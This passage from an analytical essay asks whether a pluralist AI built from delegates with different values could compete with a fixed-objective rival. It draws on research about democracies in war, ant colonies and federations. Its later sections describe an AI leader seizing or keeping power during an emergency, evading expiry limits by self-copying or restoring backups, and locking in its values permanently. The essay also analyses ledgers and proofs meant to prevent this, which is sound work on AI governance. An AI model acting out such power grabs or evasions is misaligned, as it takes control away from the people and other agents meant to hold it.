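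More fundamentally, democracy and victory may have the same causes. A rich country that is hard to invade is more likely both to become democratic and to win wars. Britain has won 35 of its 43 wars since 1648, many of them long before it was a democracy, while France has won 18 of 31. Britain, Israel and the United States account for three quarters of the victories by the most democratic states in Reiter and Stam's data, so the pattern may depend heavily on those three countries' circumstances.

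Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, found that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included draws. One of the draws was Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson's senior officials knew that escalation would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson feared that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. Having to satisfy several groups can therefore push a government into a bad war as well as keep it out of one. Delegates in a merged AI could similarly support a risky plan to protect an unrelated deal.

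Reiter replied that Vietnam may be an exception, and that judging wars by their long-term results, as some critics prefer, would also turn many autocratic victories into defeats. Germany's conquests in the Second World War are an example. But Reiter conceded that secrecy is a difficulty for the theory. A government that has to plan an attack in secret cannot test the plan in open debate. A pluralist AI might have less trouble, since its delegates could debate the plan in private, provided none of them leaked it.

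Later studies have narrowed the claim but not settled it. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015), in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, found that democracies fight alongside larger coalitions, and that coalition size accounts for most of their direct advantage, or all of it in some analyses. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that stronger states tend to win whether or not they are democratic, though democracy also had a separate positive effect.

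Bennett and Stam, in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, found that democracies are more likely than autocracies to win wars in the short run, but that this advantage fades. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) also reports that democracies appear less likely to win longer wars. Some governments change their structure when they are under threat, which makes it even harder to know whether pluralism was responsible for a victory. The record is good evidence that pluralism does not doom a state in war, but only weak evidence that it helps.

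### Borrowing on trust

In rivalries that last for decades, the need for consent may be an advantage because it helps a government borrow. The political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast make this argument in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003). Lenders worry that a ruler will borrow money for a war and then refuse to repay it. They will lend more and charge less if they can punish a leader who defaults. Liberal governments give them ways to do this, such as helping to remove the leader, and so pay less for a loan than a king who can cancel debts at will.

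Suppose lenders want to earn 4% a year on average, and lose everything if the borrower defaults. They have to charge about 5.1% if they expect a 1% chance of default each year, and about 9.5% if they expect a 5% chance. A state that can afford 10 units of interest a year could carry a debt of about 198 units in the safer case and 106 in the riskier one. The constrained government, as the safer borrower, could put almost twice as much borrowed money into the contest.

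Schultz and Weingast have applied the argument to the Dutch revolt against Spain, Britain's rivalry with France from 1689 to 1815, and the Cold War. The evidence from developing countries is less favourable. In *The Price of Power*, Kalyanpur describes work by the political scientist Sebastian Saiegh, who found that democracies in the developing world reschedule their debts more often than autocracies and pay similar interest rates. Kalyanpur attributes the difference to the original argument's assumption that creditors are domestic actors with a place in the political system. When the lenders are foreign, voters may be happy to see them lose their money.

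A pluralist AI could earn lenders' trust by giving them a delegate with a veto over any decision to default. Merely having many delegates would not be enough. With that veto, lenders might provide computing power or materials even while the AI's other goals were still under negotiation. A fixed-objective rival could offer collateral, or publish code that made repayment automatic. If nobody could verify that code, lenders would have to rely on the rival's incentive to keep borrowing, which would disappear once it no longer needed them.

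### What could a fixed-objective rival copy?

Dictatorships are a poor guide to how a fixed-objective AI would perform, because many of their weaknesses come from conflicts of interest inside the regime. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016) discusses research on how leaders who fear a coup protect themselves. They replace competent officers with loyal ones, create rival armed forces, and stop neighbouring units from communicating, all of which makes the army worse at fighting. An AI whose copies share its goal would have much less reason to do any of this. Its copies would also have little reason to flatter it or hide bad news, so a pluralist AI should not expect the informational advantage that democracies seem to have over dictators.

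The same roundtable reviews a book by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, who compared different kinds of dictatorship. Civilian dictators who could lose power to other members of the elite won their wars as often as democracies did, while dictators without such checks were more likely to lose. This suggests that a small circle with the power to remove the leader can give a state much of the benefit of caution, even if it doesn't represent everyone's interests.

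An AI could go further than these regimes by running critics that all share its goal. Dai raised a related objection, that Ngo's contrast between centralized and distributed agents has no obvious place for a group of fully autonomous agents with identical values. Such a group would have no leader to capture, and Dai expected groups of this kind to outcompete others because they coordinate so well. If such groups are possible, a rival with a fixed objective could have much of the robustness that Ngo attributes to distributed agents, and could check its plans without bargaining over their goals.

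Sah and Stiglitz considered a similar argument about human organizations, that a hierarchy can always decentralize itself and so should never do worse than a polyarchy. They replied that a boss with the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when something goes wrong, and must keep gathering information to know when that happens. Only a firm commitment not to intervene would make a decentralized hierarchy equivalent to a polyarchy. A human boss may find such a promise hard to keep, but an AI might be able to write the critics' authority into its own code. It could also let the critics block dangerous plans and leave all other decisions to a single copy.

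Choosing the critics would still be a weak point. Sah and Stiglitz compare a hierarchy, in which the person at the top picks both successors, with a polyarchy, in which each member picks one. The hierarchy is more likely to end up with two competent people, but also more likely to end up with two incompetent ones. A rival that chose all its own critics would face the same risk, and if its judgment worsened, it might replace the critics who noticed.

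Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In the example with two judges who must both approve, adding the second judge raises the average gain from 0.250 to 0.275 if their errors are independent. If the second judge copies the first one's verdict half of the time, the average gain is only 0.2625, and if it always does so, the average gain stays at 0.250. Delegates from separate founders, with different training and information, may be better at catching one another's errors. But the founders would lose some of this benefit if they ran every delegate on the single best model, which would otherwise be the easiest way to avoid being held back by a weak partner. The rival could also train its critics on different data or buy models from several developers. Such critics are useful because they think differently about the facts, which they can do while sharing a goal.

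A pluralist system whose delegates can revise their goals could adapt more easily when a goal turns out to be a mistake. Critics that share a goal can find fault with a plan for achieving it, but they cannot tell the AI that the goal is wrong. If they all want more paperclips, for example, none will object that the universe already has enough. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who later learns that neither souls nor heaven exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps by trying to avoid torture in this life. If the goal were completely fixed, the believer would have to keep acting on ever more complicated guesses about what would matter if heaven existed.

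This is a large benefit for founders who are unsure of their own values, but it may not help them win. A paperclip AI can build factories and weapons very well without evaluating whether paperclips are worth having. Its competitors would exploit its practical mistakes but have no reason to correct its values.

The ability to attract allies may be the advantage that is hardest to copy. Graham and colleagues suggest that democracies find it easier to join coalitions because they fight for things that the victors can share without any of them getting less. A pluralist AI could go further by offering an ally its own delegate, with a lasting say over what the system does. One reader of *Coalitional agency* compared this to the Persian and Roman empires, which let the peoples they absorbed keep many of their own customs and religions if they surrendered. A rival with a fixed objective could pay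 its allies, but if it gave them a say over that objective, the objective would no longer be fixed.

In the earlier contest with one leader and two slightly weaker AIs, an alliance raised the weaker side's chance of winning from 26% to more than 99%. That advantage would outweigh almost any disadvantage from negotiating. To get it, the system would have to admit new members quickly enough to affect the outcome, and each new delegate would slow its later negotiations.

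## Do pluralist orders centralize when they are threatened?

A common view is that groups whose members share decisions concentrate power when they face an enemy or a deadline. Three processes could give that impression. The members may choose to give a leader or a small committee more power because they expect to do better that way. Enemies may destroy the decentralized groups, leaving mostly centralized ones. Or a leader may use the threat as a pretext to take powers that the defence does not need.

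If groups centralize under threat because it helps them survive, a pluralist merged AI that stays plural is at a disadvantage. If leaders mainly use threats to gain power, the AI could stay plural with little disadvantage, provided it could stop its own delegates from doing the same.

### Ants choosing a nest

Colonies of the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* live in narrow cracks and have to move when a crack breaks open. Scouts search for a new site. A scout that accepts a site leads another ant there slowly, and that ant then inspects the site itself. Once a scout meets a certain number of nestmates at the site, called the quorum, it stops leading ants and starts carrying them, which is about three times as fast.

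*Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making* (Franks et al., 2003) compared ant colonies in calm conditions with colonies in harsh ones, such as wind. In harsh conditions the ants used a smaller quorum, chose sooner and made more mistakes. Buchanan and Tullock's model predicts a shift in this direction when delay becomes more harmful.

A small quorum is faster but riskier. Suppose ten scouts visit each site, and each has an 80% chance of approving a good site and a 30% chance of approving a poor one. A quorum of five would accept the poor site 15% of the time, while a quorum of two would accept it 85% of the time. If one scout reaches the good site every minute, collecting five approvals takes a little over six minutes on average, and collecting two takes two and a half. Real ants also compare sites, so these numbers probably exaggerate the risk.

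The ants centralize only in a limited sense. Fewer of them determine the outcome, but no particular ant gains authority, and a colony that moves in calm weather uses the larger quorum. Workers in the same colony also have few conflicting interests, so the experiment shows how time pressure affects a group when nobody is trying to take over.

More accurate decisions do not always take longer. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, ant colonies chose more accurately when the nest sites differed in more ways, especially in brightness, but took no longer. Moves took about 68 minutes on average, and colonies got faster with each test, even with 4 to 7 days between tests. The colonies were under no particular threat, so the result may not hold for groups that are. But clear options and practice could reduce how much accuracy a group loses when it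 has to decide quickly.

### Companies, crews and committees

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organizations react to threats in much the same way. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. Both changes push them toward the response they know best, which helps if the threat is familiar and can do harm if it is new. This thesis, known as threat rigidity, was based on a review of earlier studies, not new data.

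They also saw a benefit in centralizing, because it gives responsibility to the people closest to the organization's values and goals. In a pluralist system, no delegate fits that description, because each represents different values.

Evidence from small groups is mixed. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) describes a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take control. In another experiment, groups accepted more of their leader's suggestions under stress. But in a study of four-person groups, stress led members to ask for more opinions and compete less for leadership.

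Driskell and Salas then ran their own test with 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student believed he was working with a partner over a video link, but the partner was a recording. The partner was either a lieutenant, who outranked the students, or a seaman, whom they outranked. For each of 25 slides, the student chose which of two patterns contained more white, saw the partner's choice and made a final decision. The patterns were so similar that neither answer was clearly right, and the partner usually disagreed. Students in the stress condition expected tear gas to enter the room and believed only their own final score would count for the team.

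The table shows how often students gave up their own answer when the partner disagreed.

| Student's position | Without stress | Under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rank than partner | 43.0% | 58.9% |
| Higher rank than partner | 26.7% | 40.5% |

Students of both ranks listened more under stress, and the increase was almost as large for the higher rank as for the lower. If stress centralized authority, the higher-ranked students should have listened less. They kept their greater influence, but the gap between the ranks hardly changed.

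This is good evidence against an automatic shift of power to the top, but the experiment was very different from a real contest. The pairs had no history and nothing to bargain over, and agreeing with the partner took no extra time. A senior officer who has to collect ten opinions before a missile arrives might stop listening even if they would welcome more advice.

Research since then has not settled when threat rigidity occurs. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of work and concluded that researchers had often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions. They called for more work on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. Training may change the response. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends crew resource management, an aviation method that teaches junior crew members to speak up and captains to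 use what they hear.

### Hostile neighbours

States offer evidence about groups whose members do have conflicting interests. *Outside-In* (Gibler 2010) describes two steps by which an outside threat can centralize a state. When another country threatens the state's territory, the opposition rallies behind the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of veto players, the people or bodies that can block a policy change. The opposition seems to choose the first step, but the leader may be using the threat as a pretext for the second, which also gives the leader freedom in later decisions unrelated to the threat.

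Karreth, Tir and Gibler tested part of this account in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, using democracies with land neighbours between 1946 and 2016. They estimated how much danger neighbours posed to each democracy's territory, and found that democracies in high danger collapsed more often. Such threats also encourage large land armies, which can give leaders more power at home. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes a broader, related theory in which military conflict pressures states to centralize authority and collect more tax.

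In *Settled Borders and Regime Type*, Gibler and Tir (2010) acknowledge that earlier research had generally failed to find systematic evidence that peace leads to democracy. They suspect that researchers had confused a mere absence of fighting with a more settled peace.

A threat can also centralize one kind of decision without centralizing the rest. *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* examined 49 democracies between 1989 and 2004. Democracies under greater outside threat were less likely to give parliament a veto over military missions, but political competition in general did not necessarily suffer. A pluralist system would lose much less this way than under the rule of a single delegate, as long as whoever controlled the weapons did not use them to control everything else.

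### Necessity or pretext?

Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, examined whether governments centralize because wars require it. They studied 135 armed conflicts since 1948. They compared each country that fought with countries in its region that stayed out of conflict from five years before the war began until ten years after. Their main measure was a democracy index covering elections, limits on the executive, equal access to power, participation and public debate.

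The index was about 3% lower in the fighting countries than in the others from the first year, and 13% lower after ten years. In the year a conflict began, the chance that a country suspended its constitution rose by 16 percentage points, from a usual 5%. Censorship and purges of judges also increased. The fighting countries' institutions had not been declining beforehand and, if anything, had been improving slightly faster than those of the comparison group.

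Benmelech and Monteiro found that democracy declined in civil wars but not in wars between states. Countries that won their conflicts were nearly 40% less democratic than the comparison group after ten years, while countries that lost showed no decline. The median conflict lasted three years, yet democracy kept falling for about eight. If fighting required central control, governments should have needed it most during the war, and in wars between states too.

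Benmelech and Monteiro also compared each country's level of democracy at the start and end of its conflict. Countries that became more autocratic were no more likely to win, and countries that changed a lot in either direction were less likely to win. They conclude that war gives leaders an opportunity to take power but does not make autocracy necessary. This fits the record of democracies, which have won wars at least as often as other states.

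The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A government that is losing has a strong reason to reorganize, so centralizing could help and still be more common among losers. Only about 30 of the 135 conflicts were between states, which makes a modest effect in those wars harder to detect. Finally, the index measures democracy, and a government can have a few ministers plan the war without becoming much less democratic.

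The result is compatible with Gibler's. Benmelech and Monteiro measured changes after a conflict began, and their method deliberately removed the effect of permanent conditions such as a hostile neighbour. A state that has bordered an enemy for decades may have centralized long before the conflict began.

The results for divided societies are more worrying for a pluralist AI. After civil wars, only countries with high ethnic fractionalization became less democratic. The fractionalization index is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups:

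1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one group's share of the population. Ten delegates with equal weight would score 0.9. They would start with an agreed way to bargain, which many of these countries lacked, but an open conflict among them might do more to centralize the system than an outside rival would.

### The Dutch Republic and the United States

The provinces of the Dutch Republic turned to one leader in an emergency. The seven provinces governed themselves, and their common assembly needed unanimous agreement on war, peace and new taxes. From 1650 most of them chose not to appoint a stadtholder, who was a province's leading official and usually commanded the army. In 1672 France, England and two German bishoprics attacked, and the French overran three provinces within weeks. In July, Holland and Zeeland made the 21-year-old William III stadtholder. In August a mob in The Hague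 killed Johan de Witt, who had led the Republic without a stadtholder.

The provinces had good reason to want a single commander, but William also gained powers that had little to do with the invasion. He replaced town councillors with his supporters, and when the occupied provinces returned to the Republic, he gained control over many of their appointments. Holland had begun flooding its own land before he became stadtholder, and the water did much to stop the French.

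When William died in 1702, five provinces left the office vacant again, even though another major war with France was about to begin. The Republic fought in that war for eleven years as part of the winning coalition and ended it deep in debt. Gelderland appointed a new stadtholder in 1722, but the other four provinces waited until 1747, after another French invasion. So the provinces centralized under threat, reversed the change just before a war, and centralized again 45 years later.

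The American states centralized only after the Revolutionary War was over. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could not levy taxes. It needed the votes of nine of the 13 states for important measures and the consent of all 13 to amend the Articles. Rhode Island alone blocked a 5% import duty in 1782, and New York blocked a revised version in 1786.

By then the country had several smaller problems. British troops still occupied forts on its territory, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade, and indebted farmers had rebelled in Massachusetts. The 1787 convention in Philadelphia proposed a president and a Congress with the power to tax. The delegates also avoided the unanimity rule by letting the new Constitution take effect among any nine states that ratified it.

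The American states mostly chose to centralize, since elected conventions in the states debated and approved the change. The historian Charles Beard argued in 1913 that many of the framers also stood to gain financially from a stronger government, which would make the crisis partly a pretext. The states gave up their individual vetoes but kept many of their powers, and they divided the new central government into branches that could block one another.

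### Poland-Lithuania's veto

Under the liberum veto, any deputy in the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first used the veto to break up a session in 1652, and the practice later became common. Only one parliament passed any laws during the nearly thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. A reform in 1717 had set the Commonwealth's army at about 24,000 men, while Prussia, a much smaller country, had about 80,000 by 1740.

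Outside powers bribed deputies in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth to break up sessions with the veto, and Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to keep the veto in place. In 1772 those two and Austria took about 30% of the Commonwealth's territory. In May 1791 its parliament adopted a constitution that abolished the veto and strengthened the government. Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided up the rest of the territory.

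Unlike the Dutch and American states, Poland was clearly eliminated, but its fall does not show that slow decisions alone destroyed it. Its strong neighbours had worked to keep it from reforming, and they attacked again soon after it centralized, partly because a stronger Poland would have been harder to control. Poland's members eventually chose to centralize, but by then their enemies could prevent the change from lasting.

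The veto was also an extreme form of pluralism. Sessions organized as a "confederation" could decide by majority, and the reformers of 1791 used this procedure. The Commonwealth had this way around the veto for more than a century but seldom used it for major reform.

### Minutes to decide

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the consent of Congress, the cabinet or the military. Officers check that the order comes from the president and may refuse one that is illegal, but they have no authority to reject a legal order because they think it is unwise. The usual justification is that an attack would leave too little time for consultation. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take half as long. After the military detects and confirms the launch and briefs the president, perhaps ten minutes or less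 remain for a decision.

But the rule that only the president can order a nuclear attack is older than nuclear missiles. Harry Truman took control of further atomic attacks in August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, and a 1948 policy reserved the decision for the president. Bombers took hours to reach their targets then, and Truman wanted to keep the decision from the armed forces. Short warning times later became a reason to keep the rule.

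Short deadlines are a strong reason to let one person decide alone how to respond to an incoming attack. They do not explain why the same person also decides alone on a first strike, when there may be days to consult others.

Fear of a surprise attack also decentralized authority over American nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach the president in time. A single decision-maker is fast but easy to kill or cut off. A threatened group may therefore want several people who can each act alone, rather than a single leader or a parliament.

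### How often does the power come back?

Switzerland and Britain both centralized in the Second World War and later undid most of it. On 30 August 1939 the Swiss parliament let the Federal Council, a cabinet of seven equals, rule by decree. It also elected a general, a post that Switzerland fills only in emergencies. Even then, no member of the council ruled the others. The council was slow to give up its powers after the war, and in September 1949, 50.7% of voters approved an initiative to restore direct democracy. The emergency regime ended in 1952, but the federal income tax the council introduced for defence still exists under another name.

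Switzerland is a weak test because Germany never invaded it. Britain faced bombing and a serious risk of invasion. Parliament postponed elections and let the government control people and property by regulation, and Winston Churchill began with a War Cabinet of only five. But the Commons could still bring down a government. Churchill had come to power because Neville Chamberlain's majority fell from more than 200 to 81 in a debate on the failed campaign in Norway, and Churchill faced confidence votes in 1942. Voters replaced him in July 1945, while Britain was still at war with Japan.

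Money may be harder to get back than formal powers. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *Central and Local Government Expenditures*, looked for a "concentration process" that moved responsibility from British local councils to the central government, with wars as one possible cause. Local taxes covered 75% of the councils' current spending in 1890 and 46% in 1955, and central grants made up most of the difference.

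The timing only partly matches the wars. The share was 69% in 1910 and 70% in 1920, so the First World War had no visible effect on it. The steepest fall, from 64% to 54%, came between 1928 and 1933, when the government was reducing the taxes that farms and factories paid to councils. The Second World War is a better example, since the share fell from 56% in 1938 to 48% in 1950 and did not recover. Peacock and Wiseman wrote that their statistics gave only very general evidence of the process.

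The economist Robert Higgs argued more broadly that government in the United States ratchets upward, growing in each crisis and afterwards shrinking only part of the way back. Federal spending since 1800 seems to fit, with lasting increases after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. But only the increases from the First World War and the Depression remain clear after allowing for war-related spending. Both coincide with a change in the long-run growth of spending early in the twentieth century, and that change may have had other causes.

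Higgs replied in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that critics had wrongly treated the ratchet as a claim only about spending. This is fair, because a new agency or legal precedent can matter long after spending has fallen. But the broader claim is harder to test, since almost any government will have kept something from its last crisis.

Government can also stay large after a war because it spends the money on something else. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025), in *Defense Spending and Redistribution Across Booms and Busts*, found that after the Second World War, US military cuts made during periods of growth were followed by lasting increases in transfer payments such as pensions. Economic growth helped pay for these increases.

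*Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) is the longest comparison, covering Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States from their founding until 2010. It measures more than spending, scoring at ten-year intervals how much control member states had over 22 policy areas and their own finances, for a total of 3,871 observations. Every federation except Canada became more centralized.

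In Australia and Switzerland, every recorded change in the power to make laws went toward the centre, as did 89% of the changes in the United States. In Canada, equal numbers of policy changes went each way, and the provinces gained slightly overall. Strong loyalty to the provinces, especially in Quebec, helped them resist centralization.

War explains little of this drift. Dardanelli and colleagues found that some bursts of centralization coincided with wars and economic crises, but many steps came in ordinary times, and countries sometimes restored much of the old balance after a war. More than three quarters of the changes in law-making power were of only one point on a seven-point scale. The scores were taken every ten years, so they would miss a power that the centre took in 1941 and returned in 1949. The study therefore probably undercounts both wartime centralization and its reversal.

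A pluralist system could therefore keep its rules intact through every emergency and still end up centralized. When a leader suspends the constitution, members notice and can demand an end date, but they may miss a long series of small transfers of power, each made for a sensible reason.

### Who is missing from the record?

Historical examples can make centralization under threat look more common than it is. Driskell and Salas cite a 1940 survey by the sociologist J. O. Hertzler, who found that periods of stress or emergency preceded practically every dictatorship he examined, from Caesar's to Napoleon's. But Hertzler started with dictatorships rather than crises, so his finding doesn't show how often a crisis leads to dictatorship. If ten of 100 countries in crisis became dictatorships and none of 100 calm countries did, a crisis would have preceded every dictatorship, even though 90% of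 the crises did not lead to one.

Rome shows how much such a list can leave out. For about three centuries, the Romans appointed dictators in emergencies, for terms of at most six months. These men gave up power when the task or the term ended. Caesar, who was murdered after becoming dictator for life, is much better known than most of them.

Elimination also distorts the record. Suppose a dangerous region has 50 centralized and 50 pluralist groups. If enemies destroy 10% of the centralized groups and 40% of the pluralist ones, 45 centralized and 30 pluralist groups remain. The centralized share has risen from 50% to 60%, although no group has changed how it makes decisions. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that members had chosen to centralize.

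Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* describes how the territorial state displaced rival forms of political organization in Europe before spreading to the rest of the world. One rival was the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns that held its last general assembly in 1669. Its decline is a warning for loose alliances, but we can learn little from it about how a threat changes decisions inside a group that survives.

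The six federations that Dardanelli and colleagues studied have the opposite problem, because all of them still exist. A federation that broke apart or disappeared after losing a war could not be included. The sample would therefore contain too many federations that centralized if centralizing helped them survive, and it would miss any that broke apart because centralizing drove members to leave.

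A fairer test would start with pluralist groups before any threat appears and follow all of them, including those that later split or fall to an enemy. Of these studies, Benmelech and Monteiro's comes closest, since it compares countries before and after conflict with others that stayed at peace. But its sample starts with existing states, long after many rivals to the territorial state had disappeared.

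## Would a merged AI have to centralize, or could it keep deliberating while it competes?

A merged AI that faces a dangerous rival may lose if it stays plural, because it decides too slowly. Handing its decisions to a leader may let it win, but its delegates may never get their influence back.

### When does a delegate gain from centralizing?

Suppose the system survives with probability p if it stays plural and with probability q if it centralizes. Under central rule, the delegate expects to keep a share r of its present influence, counting whatever it gets back later. Staying plural is then worth p to the delegate and centralizing is worth qr, so the delegate gains from centralizing only if

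r > p/q

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, it must expect to keep more than 75% of its influence.

The share of its influence that a delegate should insist on keeping falls as m rises and the contest becomes harsher. In the earlier contest model, a one-month delay cut the chance of winning from 50% to 45% when m was 1, and to 13% when m was 10. If centralizing would avoid that delay, a delegate should insist on keeping about 90% when m is 1, but only about a quarter when m is 10. Delegates therefore have little reason to accept a leader in an ordinary market, but a strong reason to accept one in a winner-take-all race.

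Much depends on whether the leader will hand power back. If the leader will restore either all of a delegate's influence or none of it, r is the chance that the leader restores it, and with the original numbers r must be above 75%. A delegate that would keep a fifth of its influence even under a dishonest leader could accept a 69% chance.

Delegates may also prefer a guaranteed loss to a gamble. Suppose a delegate values influence by its square root, so that four times the influence is only twice as good. Its threshold for a guaranteed share is (0.6/0.8)², or 56% of its present influence, so it would accept a guaranteed cut to 60% but refuse a 30% risk of losing everything. A leader who openly asked for a modest permanent gain in power might therefore win more support than one who promised to give back all the added power but could not prove that it would.

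The would-be leader has very different incentives. A delegate that holds a tenth of the influence and expects to end up with all of it has an r of 10. It would gain from centralizing even if this cut the system's chance of survival from 60% to 7%. It would benefit from exaggerating both the danger and its ability to deal with it, so the other delegates should not rely on its estimates of p and q.

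Over repeated emergencies, the system could also become permanently centralized even if its delegates make a sensible choice every time. If the leader returns power 90% of the time, the delegates are right to centralize in each emergency at these odds. But if a failure to return power is permanent, a system that survives five emergencies has only a 59% chance of still being plural.

### Making the return of power credible

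A leader that has promised to return power is supposed to do so just after beating the rival, when it needs the other delegates least. AI delegates may be able to prepare for this better than human politicians can, by writing the terms of the promise into software that they have all checked.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that read one another's code before they act. One of these programs, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a formal proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because the proof system never proves anything false. Critch and colleagues had shown that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each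 needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate.

A delegate could use a similar rule, approving emergency powers only after finding a proof, based on the leader's code, that the leader will give them up by a set date. This test would never pass a false promise, but it might also reject an honest one if the shortest proof were too long to find.

The delegates may not need to see everything. Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs with only partial information about their opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. More transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful programs became more common over time.

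These programs are tiny compared with a neural network, which contains no line of code that returns power on a given date. Even short programs can be hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code, but analysing it was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are probably better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote strategies in Python and developed ways to parse their opponents' programs and adapt to them. That skill would help with a leader's written rules but would not show what its neural network will do.

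Delegates could also simulate a leader instead of reading its code. According to work reviewed in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave everyone worse off by allowing new kinds of threats.

It may be easier to leave the leader's mind alone and verify a small, simple program that controls what the leader may do. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several limits that an access-control system could enforce on an AI agent, including an expiry date and a requirement that some number of parties approve. Ten delegates could give a leader emergency powers for 30 days and require seven votes to renew them. Any four delegates could then end those powers by refusing to renew them. If the powers instead lasted until seven delegates voted to end them, the leader could keep them by winning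 over any four.

An expiry date is of little use if the leader can escape it by copying itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an AI that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each successor inherits the full spending limit, the pair can spend 200. Restoring a backup made before the AI lost some authority could also bring that authority back.

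The proposed solution is a ledger outside the AI's control, which every protected action must pass through. Successors divide whatever budget is left. When the ledger withdraws authority from one version, all versions descended from it lose authority too. The ledger treats a restored backup as a new agent with none of the old rights. An AI cannot approve its own upgrade through certifiers it secretly controls. A prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases.

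The guarantees depend on every action having to go through the ledger, and the ledger cannot undo physical changes. A leader could obey every rule and still spend its 30 days building factories that suit its own goals. The other delegates would get their votes back, but many of the decisions they cared about would already be settled.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents built on language models could make commitments based on their values, without revealing source code or a utility function. A leader might return power because it valued keeping its word. But the paper lists as an open problem how to stop agents from falsely claiming such values, and a delegate would need an answer before giving up any power on this basis.

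### Making centralization permanent

The technology that could guarantee a return of power could also be used to prevent it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make possible extreme forms of lock-in, in which some feature of the world is very unlikely ever to change. Human rulers die, and they depend on officials and soldiers with their own desires. An institution run by AIs could store its values with digital error correction, keep copies in many places and staff itself entirely with systems that share those values.

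Forethought also considers how such an institution could keep its values from drifting as its AIs learn. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of an AI with the original values and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently and let them discuss the answer, or have many AIs vote so that random changes cancel out. If the institution also faced no serious military or economic competitor, it could plausibly last for millions of years. An emergency leader that had just won the contest might have no such competitor.

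A pluralist system could use the same methods to protect its plurality. Forethought lists a requirement that future decisions be democratic as one of the values AGI could preserve, and notes that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. The founders could therefore make the rules for sharing and returning power very hard to break while leaving the system's goals open. They would have to do this before an emergency, because after one the leader might control how the rules are enforced.

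All of this depends on people learning to give AIs the values they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If a leader's values could change unpredictably as it learned, neither a permanent dictatorship nor a guaranteed return of power would be secure.

### The pressure to simplify goals

A pluralist system could also centralize without any delegate seizing power, if its members agreed to replace their negotiations with one simple objective. Dai has argued that competition may push many kinds of agent to do this. Agents that maximize an explicit utility function can merge easily, so others may rewrite themselves as maximizers to join the winning coalition or defend themselves against it. Dai thought humans and human-aligned AIs would face the same pressure, and would probably give in before they fully understood what their utility functions should be.

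Centralizing would defeat the purpose for founders who formed a pluralist AI because they were unsure of their values. They would become faster and easier to deal with by committing to their current best guess about those values.

Ngo first thought that maximizers with explicit utility functions would not be competitive enough to matter, much as hand-written symbolic AI cannot compete with deep learning. But examples such as company takeovers and royal marriages persuaded Ngo that simple, legible goals make mergers easier. When Dai asked for reasons to be optimistic anyway, Ngo gave three.

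One argument in Ngo's reply is that the universe is very big, which leaves a huge amount of room for bargains that benefit everyone. A reader who agreed with much of the reply found this part unconvincing, because they gave most weight to values with linear returns, under which twice the resources are always twice as good. An agent with such values would prefer a 60% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half, however large the universe was. It could still gain from a bargain if fighting would destroy resources, or if each side could make better use of different ones, as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs could. The size of the universe is therefore a poor measure of how much room there is for bargains.

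Ngo also points out that few existing agents would want much simpler goals if given a free choice, so they share an interest in limiting this kind of competition. As in an arms race, each might be tempted to break an agreement to do so. But much of the advantage of simple goals comes from showing them to potential partners, so an agent that cheated by simplifying its goals would find it hard to hide. It could more easily hide a change that only made its internal decisions faster.

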